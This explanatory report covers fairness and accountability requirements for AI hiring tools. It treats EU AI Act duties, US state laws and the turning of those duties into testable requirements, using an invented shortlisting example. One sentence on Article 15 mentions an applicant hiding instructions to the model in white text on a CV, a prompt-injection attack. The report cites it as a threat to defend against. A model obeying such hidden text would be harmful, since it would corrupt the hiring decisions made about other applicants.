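# Fairness and accountability requirements in AI development: writing them, testing them, documenting them, and what that costs

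## What fairness and accountability requirements are, and where they enter development

A *fairness requirement* states how an AI system must treat groups or individuals, precisely enough that a test can show whether the system meets it. An *accountability requirement* states who must explain the system's behaviour, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor. Both matter most where a system helps to decide who gets a job interview, a loan or medical treatment. Some of these requirements come from law, others from principles that companies publish for themselves.

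Many fairness requirements are too imprecise. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a loan approval system must treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background. A developer cannot measure that, and the rule would stop a lender from looking at income if it were taken literally. A companion review, *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025), covers 65 blog posts, reports and guidelines from outside academia. It identifies 18 passages that explain fairness as non-discrimination or equal treatment, and 8 that give a computable statistical criterion.

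### An example product and some legal terms

In an invented example, a software company builds a tool that reads job applications and shortlists candidates for a recruiter. Before selling it, the company tries it on 1,000 past applicants, 600 men and 400 women.

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability. *Direct discrimination* (disparate treatment, in American usage) means treating someone worse because of such an attribute, as the tool would if it took points off every application from a woman. *Disparate impact*, which European law calls indirect discrimination, means that a rule or system looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. For example, if the tool takes points off for gaps in employment, it will mark down more women than men wherever women take most of the parental leave, even though the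 rule doesn't mention sex. An employer can sometimes defend such a rule by showing that the job needs it, so a company has to know which kind of discrimination it is dealing with.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides responsibility between two kinds of organisation. The *provider* develops a system, or pays someone else to, and markets it under its own name. The *deployer* uses it in its own work. Here the software company is the provider, and every employer that buys the tool is a deployer.

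### From a principle to a person who answers

Between a company's promise to be fair and any evidence that it has kept the promise lies a chain of six links.

| Link | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The company promises to treat applicants fairly. | The team looks only for harms that a law happens to name. |
| Duty | Employment law forbids hiring practices that disadvantage women without good reason. | The promise gives way to the next deadline, because breaking it costs nothing. |
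| Requirement | The tool must shortlist women at no less than a stated fraction of the rate for men. | Each engineer works with a private meaning of "fair". |
| Test | An engineer runs the tool on the 1,000 applications and counts. | The company believes that it complies and has no way of knowing. |
| Recorded result | A dated file holds the counts, the data and the version of the tool. | A rejected applicant complains a year later, and nobody can reconstruct what the tool did. |
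| Person who answers | A named manager must explain the result and can stop the release. | The file shows a failure and the tool goes on sale anyway. |

Software engineers call the ability to follow such a chain traceability. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a standard definition, roughly the degree to which the reason for each part of a product can be established, and adds a stricter requirement. A release is *justifiable* only if the evidence available at the time supported it. In the example, a file that links the release to a failed test is traceable, but the failed test does not support the release.

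Agreement on a principle does not justify the specific requirements derived from it. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that each step from principle to norm to low-level requirement involves a new value judgement and needs its own justification. For example, everyone may agree that hiring should be fair, but that agreement does not support any particular fraction in the third row of the table.

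In practice, organisations often set requirements but fail to test for them properly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The few studies that looked closely at finance, human resources and healthcare found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

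Real projects are also messier than this chain. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people work out what a principle means when they apply it to particular data and users, rather than starting with a finished principle that engineers carry out well or badly. Principles and practice therefore influence each other. The paper's evidence is 14 interviews about AI systems against human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone shares the moral aim but people still disagree about what it demands. The sample is small, but the point seems right for hiring too, where a team may discover what it means by "qualified" only when it has to label the applications.

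### Fairness, transparency and accountability

Company principles tend to list fairness, transparency and accountability together. Fairness concerns how an AI tool treats people, transparency concerns what outsiders can find out about it, and accountability concerns who must justify the outcome and repair it. A company that disclosed that its tool shortlists women at half the rate of men, and went on selling it, would be transparent but not fair or accountable.

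Most recent work on accountability starts from political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, requires five components for accountability: actor, forum, standards, process and implications. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) reduce accountability to questions that a project can answer in advance: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They consider transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient.

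Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction, citing the Magna Carta of 1215, which let 25 barons demand redress from the king of England and use force if he refused. Kun also includes a step that most definitions leave out, changing the system itself, because the purpose of accountability is better conduct in future. In *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), the process similarly ends in a judgment and possibly a required remedy. For the shortlisting tool, the remedy might be to retrain the model and reconsider the applicants it wrongly rejected.

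Naming the accountable person beforehand matters because afterwards everyone can blame someone else. Cooper and colleagues revisit four barriers to accountability that one of them, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, described in 1996: many people contribute to a harm, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software firms own their products without accepting liability for them. All four fit the example. The employer blames the vendor, the vendor blames the recruiters whose past decisions the model learned from, and the recruiter on duty says that the computer produced the list.

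### Where unfairness arises

Development runs from problem definition through data collection, training, testing and release to monitoring. Unfairness can arise at any of these stages, and a remedy that works at one may not work at another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One notices that a smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and reduces the problem by adding photographs of women to the data. The other has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates and seldom picks women. She also adds many more women to the data, but the model still seldom picks them.

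The colleague's trouble began at *problem definition*, with a biased target. No database records who would have been good at a job, so the model learned to predict human assessors' ratings. If the assessors marked women down, adding women to the data adds more examples of women marked down. Do-Ngoc and Carmel observe that developers tend to treat such choices of problem, stand-in and "ground truth" as technical, and leave ethics to a separate review of the finished system. In their field, some developers treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work.

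At *data collection*, the usual fault is an unrepresentative sample. If the shortlisting tool learns from years in which few women applied, it will have fewer examples of women's applications and will probably make more mistakes on them. Suresh and Guttag note that even a representative sample may include too few examples of a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. Accurate records can also reflect past discrimination, a problem called historical bias. If an employer once kept women out of senior posts, its records will accurately show that women lack senior experience, and a model that rewards such experience will repeat the exclusion.

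During *training* the model can find a proxy for sex, so deleting the column that records it doesn't solve the problem, though engineers often assume it does. A women's college, a netball club or a career break carries much of the same information, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that blindness to the attribute fails for this reason. Training can also apply one pattern to groups for which the same fact means different things. A two-year gap on a CV may be parental leave for one applicant and a long failed job search for another.

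*Testing* can hide all of this if the test data are lopsided. Suresh and Guttag cite two standard collections of face images in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4 and 4.4 percent of the pictures. A face analysis product could fail badly on dark-skinned women and still score well overall.

After *release*, people may use a system for something its makers did not intend. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, describes a common shift in which a system meant to assist a decision ends up making it. For example, a recruiter who was supposed to read every application starts reading only the shortlist. Systems also need *monitoring* because conditions change. When the employer begins to advertise in another country, the applicant pool shifts, and a good result on 1,000 past applicants is weak evidence of how well the system will work for the new ones.

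In the documents that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, data was the most frequently mentioned cause of unfairness, with 112 passages against 48 for the design of the model. But among passages about remedies, 55 concerned training and correcting bias there, while only 14 concerned requirements and policy. Counts of passages in blog posts show what people write about, not how often systems fail. Academic research has a similar imbalance. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, classified 95 studies and found a concentration on adjusting a model's outputs after training, little work on the early stages, and few methods close to industrial use.

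### Why fairness is unlike other quality requirements

Fairness is about how errors and benefits are distributed between groups, so a company can't specify it with an overall average, as it might for speed or accuracy. One of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed made this mistake, saying that a model with accuracy above 80 percent is fair. A tool that is 90 percent accurate on the 1,000 applicants makes 100 wrong decisions. If 30 of them affect the 600 men and 70 affect the 400 women, the error rate is 5 percent for men and 17.5 percent for women.

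Reasonable definitions of fairness also conflict. Suppose a larger share of the men than of the women in the sample is qualified. A tool that shortlists every qualified applicant and nobody else will then shortlist a smaller share of the women. The tool is unfair if fairness means shortlisting equal shares of men and women, but fair if it means treating equally qualified applicants equally. Further testing cannot settle which definition to use. Mittelstadt objects that the word "fair" in statements of principle hides disagreements like this until somebody has to build something.

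The people harmed are usually not the customers, either. Applicants bear the errors of a hiring tool that employers buy. Mittelstadt contrasts this with medicine, where doctor and patient share an aim at some basic level and the profession enforces duties to the patient, whereas a private AI developer owes its main duties to shareholders. An employer also loses when the tool rejects a good candidate, but an employer with a full shortlist never sees who is missing from it. Rejected applicants seldom learn why they got no interview, so the developer doesn't get the complaints that normally drive a company to fix a defect. The practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features.

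### From principles to practice

Current interest in these requirements began with a wave of ethics statements. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI principles, 88 percent of them issued after 2016. Justice or fairness appeared in 68 and responsibility or accountability in 60, but only 3 addressed developers or designers specifically. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, complained that the debate had settled what ethical AI should be but neglected how to build it, and cited a survey in which 79 percent of technology workers wanted practical resources. Checklists followed, as did free toolkits that compute fairness measures, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Laws then turned some of the principles into duties. Deng and colleagues trace the effect inside companies. In the early studies they reviewed,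 many developers had never tested for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public scandal. From 2023 on, many developers describe established procedures and specialised jobs. More than 120 of the 161 studies still report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Nearly all of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers in interviews, surveys and workshops, and only two of the studies ran a controlled experiment.

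## Finding out which legal duties apply

A team can find its legal duties by asking what people will use the system for, where they will use it and which role the company plays. In the running example, the software company sells a hiring tool to employers in the European Union, New York City, Colorado, Illinois and California. It is the developer in all of these places, and its customers make the hiring decisions.

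Ordinary discrimination law should come first on the list in all five places. It is already in force, and it applies whether a person or a program picks the candidates. The newer AI laws mostly add duties to test, document and disclose.

### Use, place and role

The EU AI Act's main requirements apply to *high-risk systems*. Annex III lists most of the uses that count as high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts some narrow tasks, such as converting CVs to a standard layout, but never an Annex III system that profiles people, such as a tool that scores applicants on predicted suitability. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) similarly covers technology whose scores, rankings or recommendations affect the outcome of a hiring decision, and excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader. Adding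 a button that sorts applications by "best match" could therefore bring a simple CV viewer under both laws. Since February 2025 the EU has also banned most systems that infer emotions at work, so the company should not add one to a video interview.

Which laws apply depends more on where employers and applicants are than on where the developer is. The AI Act covers any company in the world that sells a high-risk system in the EU. Colorado's statute protects job applicants who live in the state, so an employer that advertises one remote job may have to follow several laws.

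Under the AI Act, an employer that buys the shortlisting tool becomes its provider if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it. An employer also becomes a provider if it takes a general writing assistant and starts ranking applicants with it. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If the company developing the tool builds it on another firm's language model, the two firms must agree in writing what information and access the supplier will give.

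### What the AI Act requires of the provider

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them through design where it can, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The most important clause for fairness testing, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the amended text, requires the provider to test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The team therefore records its fairness measure and pass mark in a dated file before it runs the tool on the 1,000 past applicants, so that it can't look at the result and then pick a measure the tool passes. The Act leaves the choice of measure and pass mark to the provider.

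Article 10 governs the data for training, validation and testing, and contains the bias examination. The provider must look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out several other duties that bear on the example:

- The company must record where the data came from and why someone first collected it.
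- It must state its assumptions about what the data measure. If the label "qualified" means that a past recruiter liked the applicant, this is where the company has to write that down.
- It must pay particular attention to cases in which the system's outputs influence later inputs. The people whom the tool shortlists this year may become next year's examples of good candidates.
- It must identify gaps in the data and how to address them. A sample of 400 women may contain too few disabled women to support any conclusion about them.
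- The data must suit the place of use. Applications from Germany are weak evidence about applicants in Spain.

Article 10 does not name the groups to compare or set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". It also concerns data sets, whereas applicants are harmed by the finished tool's output. A company could document its data carefully and still sell a tool that shortlists too few women, so the testing duty in Article 9 matters as much as the bias examination.

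Articles 11 to 15 describe things that the company has to write or build:

- Article 11 requires a *technical file*, the documentation that Annex IV lists, before the tool goes on sale.
- Article 12 requires the software to log events automatically, so that someone can later trace how it behaved.
- Article 13 requires instructions that let an employer interpret the output. Where appropriate they must state how well the tool performs for particular groups, so an employer should learn from them if it makes more mistakes on women.
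- Article 14 requires a design that lets a recruiter understand the tool's limits, resist the habit of accepting every suggestion, and override or stop it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and security. For instance, the tool should withstand an applicant who hides instructions to the model in white text on a CV.

Article 17 requires a *quality management system*, meaning written procedures for developing and monitoring the product. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists what the system must cover, from design control and test schedules to incident reports, and ends with an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. This framework is the closest the Act comes to requiring that a named person be accountable.

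Before selling the tool, the provider must also carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the requirements. For hiring tools, the provider does this without an outside body. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that European products carry, and registers the system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists these three steps among the provider's duties.

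### What the employer owes

As deployer, the employer must follow the tool's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that the tool, even when used as instructed, may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it is using such a system on them. Before using the tool on its own staff, for example for promotions, it must inform them and their representatives.

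The employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An applicant who complains of discrimination a year after a rejection may therefore find that the employer has lawfully deleted them. Colorado requires compliance records to be kept for three years, and California requires data from such systems to be kept for four. A company selling in all these places will probably design for the longest period, but must then justify that period under European data protection law, which limits how long anyone may keep personal data.

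Article 27 adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, but most private employers don't have to do one. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A supermarket chain that shortlists applicants with the tool wouldn't need an assessment, but a city hospital that shortlists nurses with it would have to describe how it uses the tool, whom this affects, what harm could follow and what it would do about that harm.

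### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare outcomes between groups, the company has to know who belongs to which group. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The company can therefore compare the 600 men with the 400 women under the ordinary rules, but needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups or to study applicants with a disability.

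Until July 2026, Article 10(5) of the AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data to examine bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may still use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary for the bias examination. Deployers, and the makers and users of other AI systems, may now do so too, though the permission does not oblige them to look for bias. Article 4a already applies, so a company can begin testing long before its other duties start.

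The company may use these data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It must limit re-use, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, restrict and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass them to other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The permanent file should therefore hold counts for each group instead of individual records. Read literally, the ban on sharing also keeps the records from outside auditors, who are often best placed to find problems the company does not want to see.

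Article 4a also doesn't supply the data. If employers never asked applicants about their ethnicity, the company has no ethnicity data to analyse, even though it is allowed to.

### The new dates and relief for smaller firms

The EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, nine days before most duties for high-risk AI were due to start. The duties for Annex III uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

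Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amended law, the exemption covers a type and model rather than each copy, so if the company sells one copy of the shortlisting tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A hiring tool would soon become a poor product without updates, so the exemption's usefulness depends largely on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design, which is unclear from the regulation.

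Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), broadly those with fewer than 250 staff, may fill in a simplified version of the technical file, and so may "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. Both may scale their quality management to their size. SMEs with no partner or linked companies may also meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, which previously only firms with fewer than ten staff could do. The bias examination still applies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the clause that keeps firms using the simplified options bound by Articles 9 to 15.

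Under the omnibus, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, now request an AI company's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. They keep any power they have under other laws to demand it directly.

### What a harmonised standard is worth

Because the Act is so general, providers want a technical document that specifies what is enough to comply. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which the European Ombudsman describes as automatic compliance with the corresponding law. The presumption covers only the matters the standard addresses. Where it applies, a regulator that doubts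 the company's compliance has to show where it falls short.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to support the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that it was published in July 2026, but publication alone has no legal effect. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it can therefore claim to meet Article 17.

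A company cannot claim to meet Article 10 by following EN 18286, because other standards are meant to cover risk management, data governance and accuracy, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body. The European standard on logging was still a draft in July 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The company can therefore prove that it has a good testing procedure before any official document defines a good test.

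### The dispute over the delay

The European Union justified the later dates by saying that the standards and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than the benefit of starting on time. The record supports the factual part of this argument. Even the first standard gained legal force ten weeks after the original deadline, so no provider could have relied on a presumption of conformity on that date. Firms would have spent money following their own interpretation of "sufficiently representative" and might have had to redo the work.

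The objection to the delay is that it postpones protection without fixing the rules. If a tool rejects an applicant in early 2027, the applicant has no right under the Act to learn that a high-risk system was involved. The wording of the bias examination requirement is unchanged and still sets no measure or threshold. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 tied the start to the availability of standards and other support, with the present dates as the latest possible start, but the final law fixes the dates whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the same argument for delay will return in 2027. Each extra month also lets more systems onto the market under the exemption for existing designs.

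Missing standards made compliance uncertain and expensive, but not impossible. Under Article 17, providers must document their own means of compliance where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement. The case for delay is fairly strong for the conformity assessment and the technical file, which need agreed methods and working authorities. It is much weaker for telling applicants about the tool, which requires no standard, or for comparing shortlisting rates between men and women, which engineers already know how to do. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for those two duties.

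### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad American statute on AI discrimination. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and it required deployers to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. The law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the state postponed it to 30 June 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the attorney general had also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer.

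On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the earlier law from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes the change as a shift towards transparency, disclosure and consumer rights.

The developer must give each employer a statement of the tool's intended and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also notify employers of material updates. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, if it rejects them, explain in plain language within 30 days what part the tool played. A rejected applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have access to the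 relevant evidence and have authority to overturn the decision, and may not simply default to the tool's output.

Nothing in this list requires anyone to run a fairness test. The developer has to disclose *known* limitations, so one that never compared men with women has less to disclose than one that did. Liability, however, gives companies a reason to test. The statute confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination law, with fault divided by their share in the violation. A developer is liable only when the employer used the tool as intended. Contracts that shift a party's own liability for discrimination onto the other are generally void, so a developer generally can't make its customers pay for its mistakes.

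Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is still possible. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general must also write rules on the explanations and on human review by 1 January 2027, so employers could receive the final rules on the day they must start following them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay that date.

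### New York City, Illinois and California

The other three places had narrower rules at the start of 2026. A team should check for amendments before each release, because American rules in this area change quickly.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is the only one of these laws that requires an outside test before a tool can be used. An employer may screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by ethnic group and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no pass mark, and the audit need not cover age or disability. The law applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any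 other criterion. The duty falls on the employer, although a vendor may arrange the audit. The software company cannot audit its own product. Data from its trial on 1,000 past applicants would count as "test data", which an auditor may use only when there are too few records from real use.

Illinois HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI in recruitment or hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and must give notice that they use AI. The law doesn't prescribe a test, but employers have good reason to demand one because they are liable even for effects they didn't intend.

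California has two sets of rules. Civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems. Under them, a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well and how recently, and what it did about the results. An employer can therefore use a good test in its defense, and an applicant can point to the lack of one. The regulations also treat some vendors as the employer's agents, which could make the software company directly liable. Separate privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, require larger businesses to give notice, explain how the system works and, with exceptions, let people opt out. These cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer whose recruiters really review every application may be exempt.

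### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American federal law forbids hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, then gave staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

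Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. That statute has not changed, and an executive order can't repeal it. If a firm stops testing because the federal agency has lost interest, rejected applicants can still sue it, and several states can still enforce their own laws against it. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let older applicants pursue a collective claim against Workday, a company that sells hiring software, over its screening tools.

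Lowenstein Sandler notes that a federal executive order also challenges state AI laws. The order cannot cancel a state statute, but it can encourage lawsuits like the one in Colorado. Companies should therefore plan for the dates in the statutes and follow the court cases.

### Voluntary frameworks

Companies often list three other documents alongside these laws, although no law in the five places requires a hiring tool to follow them. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, organises the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and an outside body can certify a company against it. IEEE 7003, from an engineers' association, describes how to identify and document bias in an algorithm.

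Voluntary frameworks such as the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 can help a team organise its work, and a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract, but they have little legal value. SB 24-205 would have given a defence to companies that followed either of these two and cured their violations, but its replacement has no such clause. In the EU, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though following EN 18286 creates one for Article 17. If a sales brochure describes a product as "certified", the buyer should ask which standard the certificate covers.

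### The resulting list of duties

| Duty | Who owes it | Evidence it demands | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 9: manage risks and test | Provider | Measures and thresholds set in advance, with dated results | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, Article 10: examine data for bias | Provider | Data sources, assumptions, gaps, biases found and corrections | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, Articles 11 to 15: document and design the tool | Provider | Technical file, logs, instructions, oversight controls, accuracy results | 2 December 2027 |
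| EU, Article 17: manage quality | Provider | Written procedures and assigned responsibilities | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, Article 26: oversee the tool and inform people | Employer | Logs, trained overseers, notices to applicants and staff | 2 December 2027 |
| EU, Article 27: assess effects on rights | Public employers and private providers of public services | Written impact assessment | 2 December 2027 |
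| EU, Article 4a: protect sensitive data in bias work | Whoever processes the data | Reasons for necessity, access records, proof of deletion | Since 27 July 2026 |
| Colorado: document the tool | Developer | Statement of uses, data and limits; update notices; three years of records | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: inform applicants and reconsider decisions | Employer | Notices, explanations within 30 days, records of human review | 1 January 2027 |
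| New York City: annual bias audit | Employer or employment agency | Independent audit, published summary, notices to candidates | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
| Illinois: avoid discriminatory effects and give notice | Employer | Notices; test results are useful but not compulsory | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California civil rights rules: avoid discrimination | Employer, and some vendors as its agents | Four years of records; bias tests count in court | Since 1 October 2025 |
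| California privacy rules: notice, access and opt-out | Larger businesses whose tools replace human decisions | Notices, answers to requests, risk assessment | 1 January 2027 for automated decisions |
| US federal law: avoid unjustified disparate impact | Employer | Proof that a practice with unequal effects is job-related and necessary | In the statute since 1991 |

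## Turning a duty into a requirement that can be tested

None of these duties comes with a number that an engineer could check. The law forbids hiring practices that disadvantage women without good reason, but the company has to work out what that means for its own tool. Machine learning makes this harder because an AI system learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a developer wrote. This makes its behaviour difficult to anticipate, as Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) note in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?* Nobody can find the unfairness by reading the code, so a fairness requirement has to describe results across a group of people.

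### The steps in order

The team starts by listing the people the tool affects and how it could harm each of them. It helps to describe each harm as an event in somebody's life that an engineer can look for, such as "a qualified woman never reaches the recruiter" rather than "bias against women". A blind applicant may send a CV in a format that the tool misreads, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software played a part. Ten of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed consulted stakeholders or experts when collecting fairness requirements, but the people they mention in the published quotations are mostly supervisors, clients and colleagues. The company should talk to applicants too.

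Next, the team finds the point at which each harm occurs. The shortlisting tool reads a CV, scores it, ranks it and shows a list, and a woman can drop out at any of these stages. If recruiters read only the first 50 names, the harm occurs at that cutoff, even though the software never rejected anyone. One component's output can also cause harm in another. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, describe a bank whose money-laundering check may lawfully use nationality. The bank feeds the resulting risk score into a second model that sets credit limits, so nationality influences lending. A right-to-work check could affect a hiring tool's scores in the same way.

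Ramadan and colleagues list four things that a written requirement should settle: whom it protects, which characteristics must not make a difference, which criteria the system may use even if they affect groups unequally, and which notion of fairness applies. Teams easily forget the permitted criteria. For example, a hospital may require a nursing licence even if fewer men hold one. If the requirement doesn't allow for this, a hiring tool that correctly checks for the licence could fail the fairness test.

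Each requirement also needs an owner who can stop a release. *Moving Beyond Principles* (Burtscher and Dolata, 2026) uses 60 academic, policy and practitioner sources to build a matrix that sorts fairness practices by organisational role and by how binding they are. A small company can just write a name beside each requirement, provided that person has the authority to stop a release. In the interviews, technical staff and domain experts helped to interpret fairness requirements in 9 cases and managers in 4, so the people who understand a requirement may be unable to enforce it.

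Finally, the team adds a test to the requirement, along with the data for the test and the consequence of failure, and records which duty the requirement serves. If Colorado's attorney general issues new rules on explanations, the company can use this record to find which requirements to revise. An engineer who wants to delete an inconvenient requirement can also see which law it comes from.

### One fairness requirement from start to finish

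The company begins with the sentence "The tool must be fair to women." After going through the steps, it has the following record.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A qualified woman never reaches the recruiter because the tool leaves her off the shortlist. |
| Duty served | Employment law on sex discrimination; the testing duty in Article 9 of the AI Act |
| Population | All men and women who apply through the tool, including those whose CVs it fails to read |
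| Outcome | The applicant appears on the shortlist that the recruiter sees. |
| Permitted criteria | Licences and qualifications that the vacancy demands, listed for each vacancy |
| Measure | BLANK A: how to compare the outcomes of women and men |
| Threshold | BLANK B: the worst result that still passes |
| Dataset | Past applicants, version 1.0: 600 men and 400 women |
| Confidence level | 95 percent |
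| Release rule | The tool goes on sale only if the whole confidence interval for the measure lies on the passing side of the threshold. |
| Owner | The head of product, by name |

The requirement reads, "On version 1.0 of the past-applicant dataset, BLANK A for women and men shall meet BLANK B at a confidence level of 95 percent, or the company shall not release the tool." The next step is to choose the measure (BLANK A) and the threshold (BLANK B). This deserves a separate decision because the same tool can pass under one measure and fail under another.

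The population needs to include applicants whose CVs the tool could not read, or the test would miss anyone excluded at that stage. The dataset needs a version number because otherwise someone could remove unfavourable records and run the test again.

The requirement includes a confidence level because 400 women are only a sample. A shortlisting rate measured on 400 people has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points, so a tool could pass by luck. The release rule treats an inconclusive result as a failure, and the company must collect more data before it sells the tool. If inconclusive results counted as passes, the company would have an incentive to test on as few women as possible.

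### A rejection that people can contest and a notice that they can read

Accountability and transparency duties can go through the same steps, but their tests involve people as well as software. The numbers below are invented.

| Part | Contestable rejection | Understandable notice |
|---|---|---|
| Duty served | Logging under Article 12 of the AI Act; Colorado's right to have a person reconsider | The duty to inform applicants in the AI Act and in Colorado |
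| Population | Everyone whom an employer rejects after using the tool | Everyone who applies, including people who use a screen reader or read the language poorly |
| Outcome | A reviewer can reconstruct what the tool did and can reverse the rejection. | A reader knows that the employer uses the tool, what part it plays and how to ask for a review. |
| Test | Someone from outside the team reconstructs 50 rejections from the log. A reviewer then handles 20 mock appeals, 10 of which contain a planted error. | Thirty people from outside the company read the notice and answer three questions about it. |
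| Threshold | All 50 reconstructed; at least 9 of the 10 errors corrected; at most 1 of the 10 sound rejections reversed | At least 27 of the 30 answer every question correctly. |
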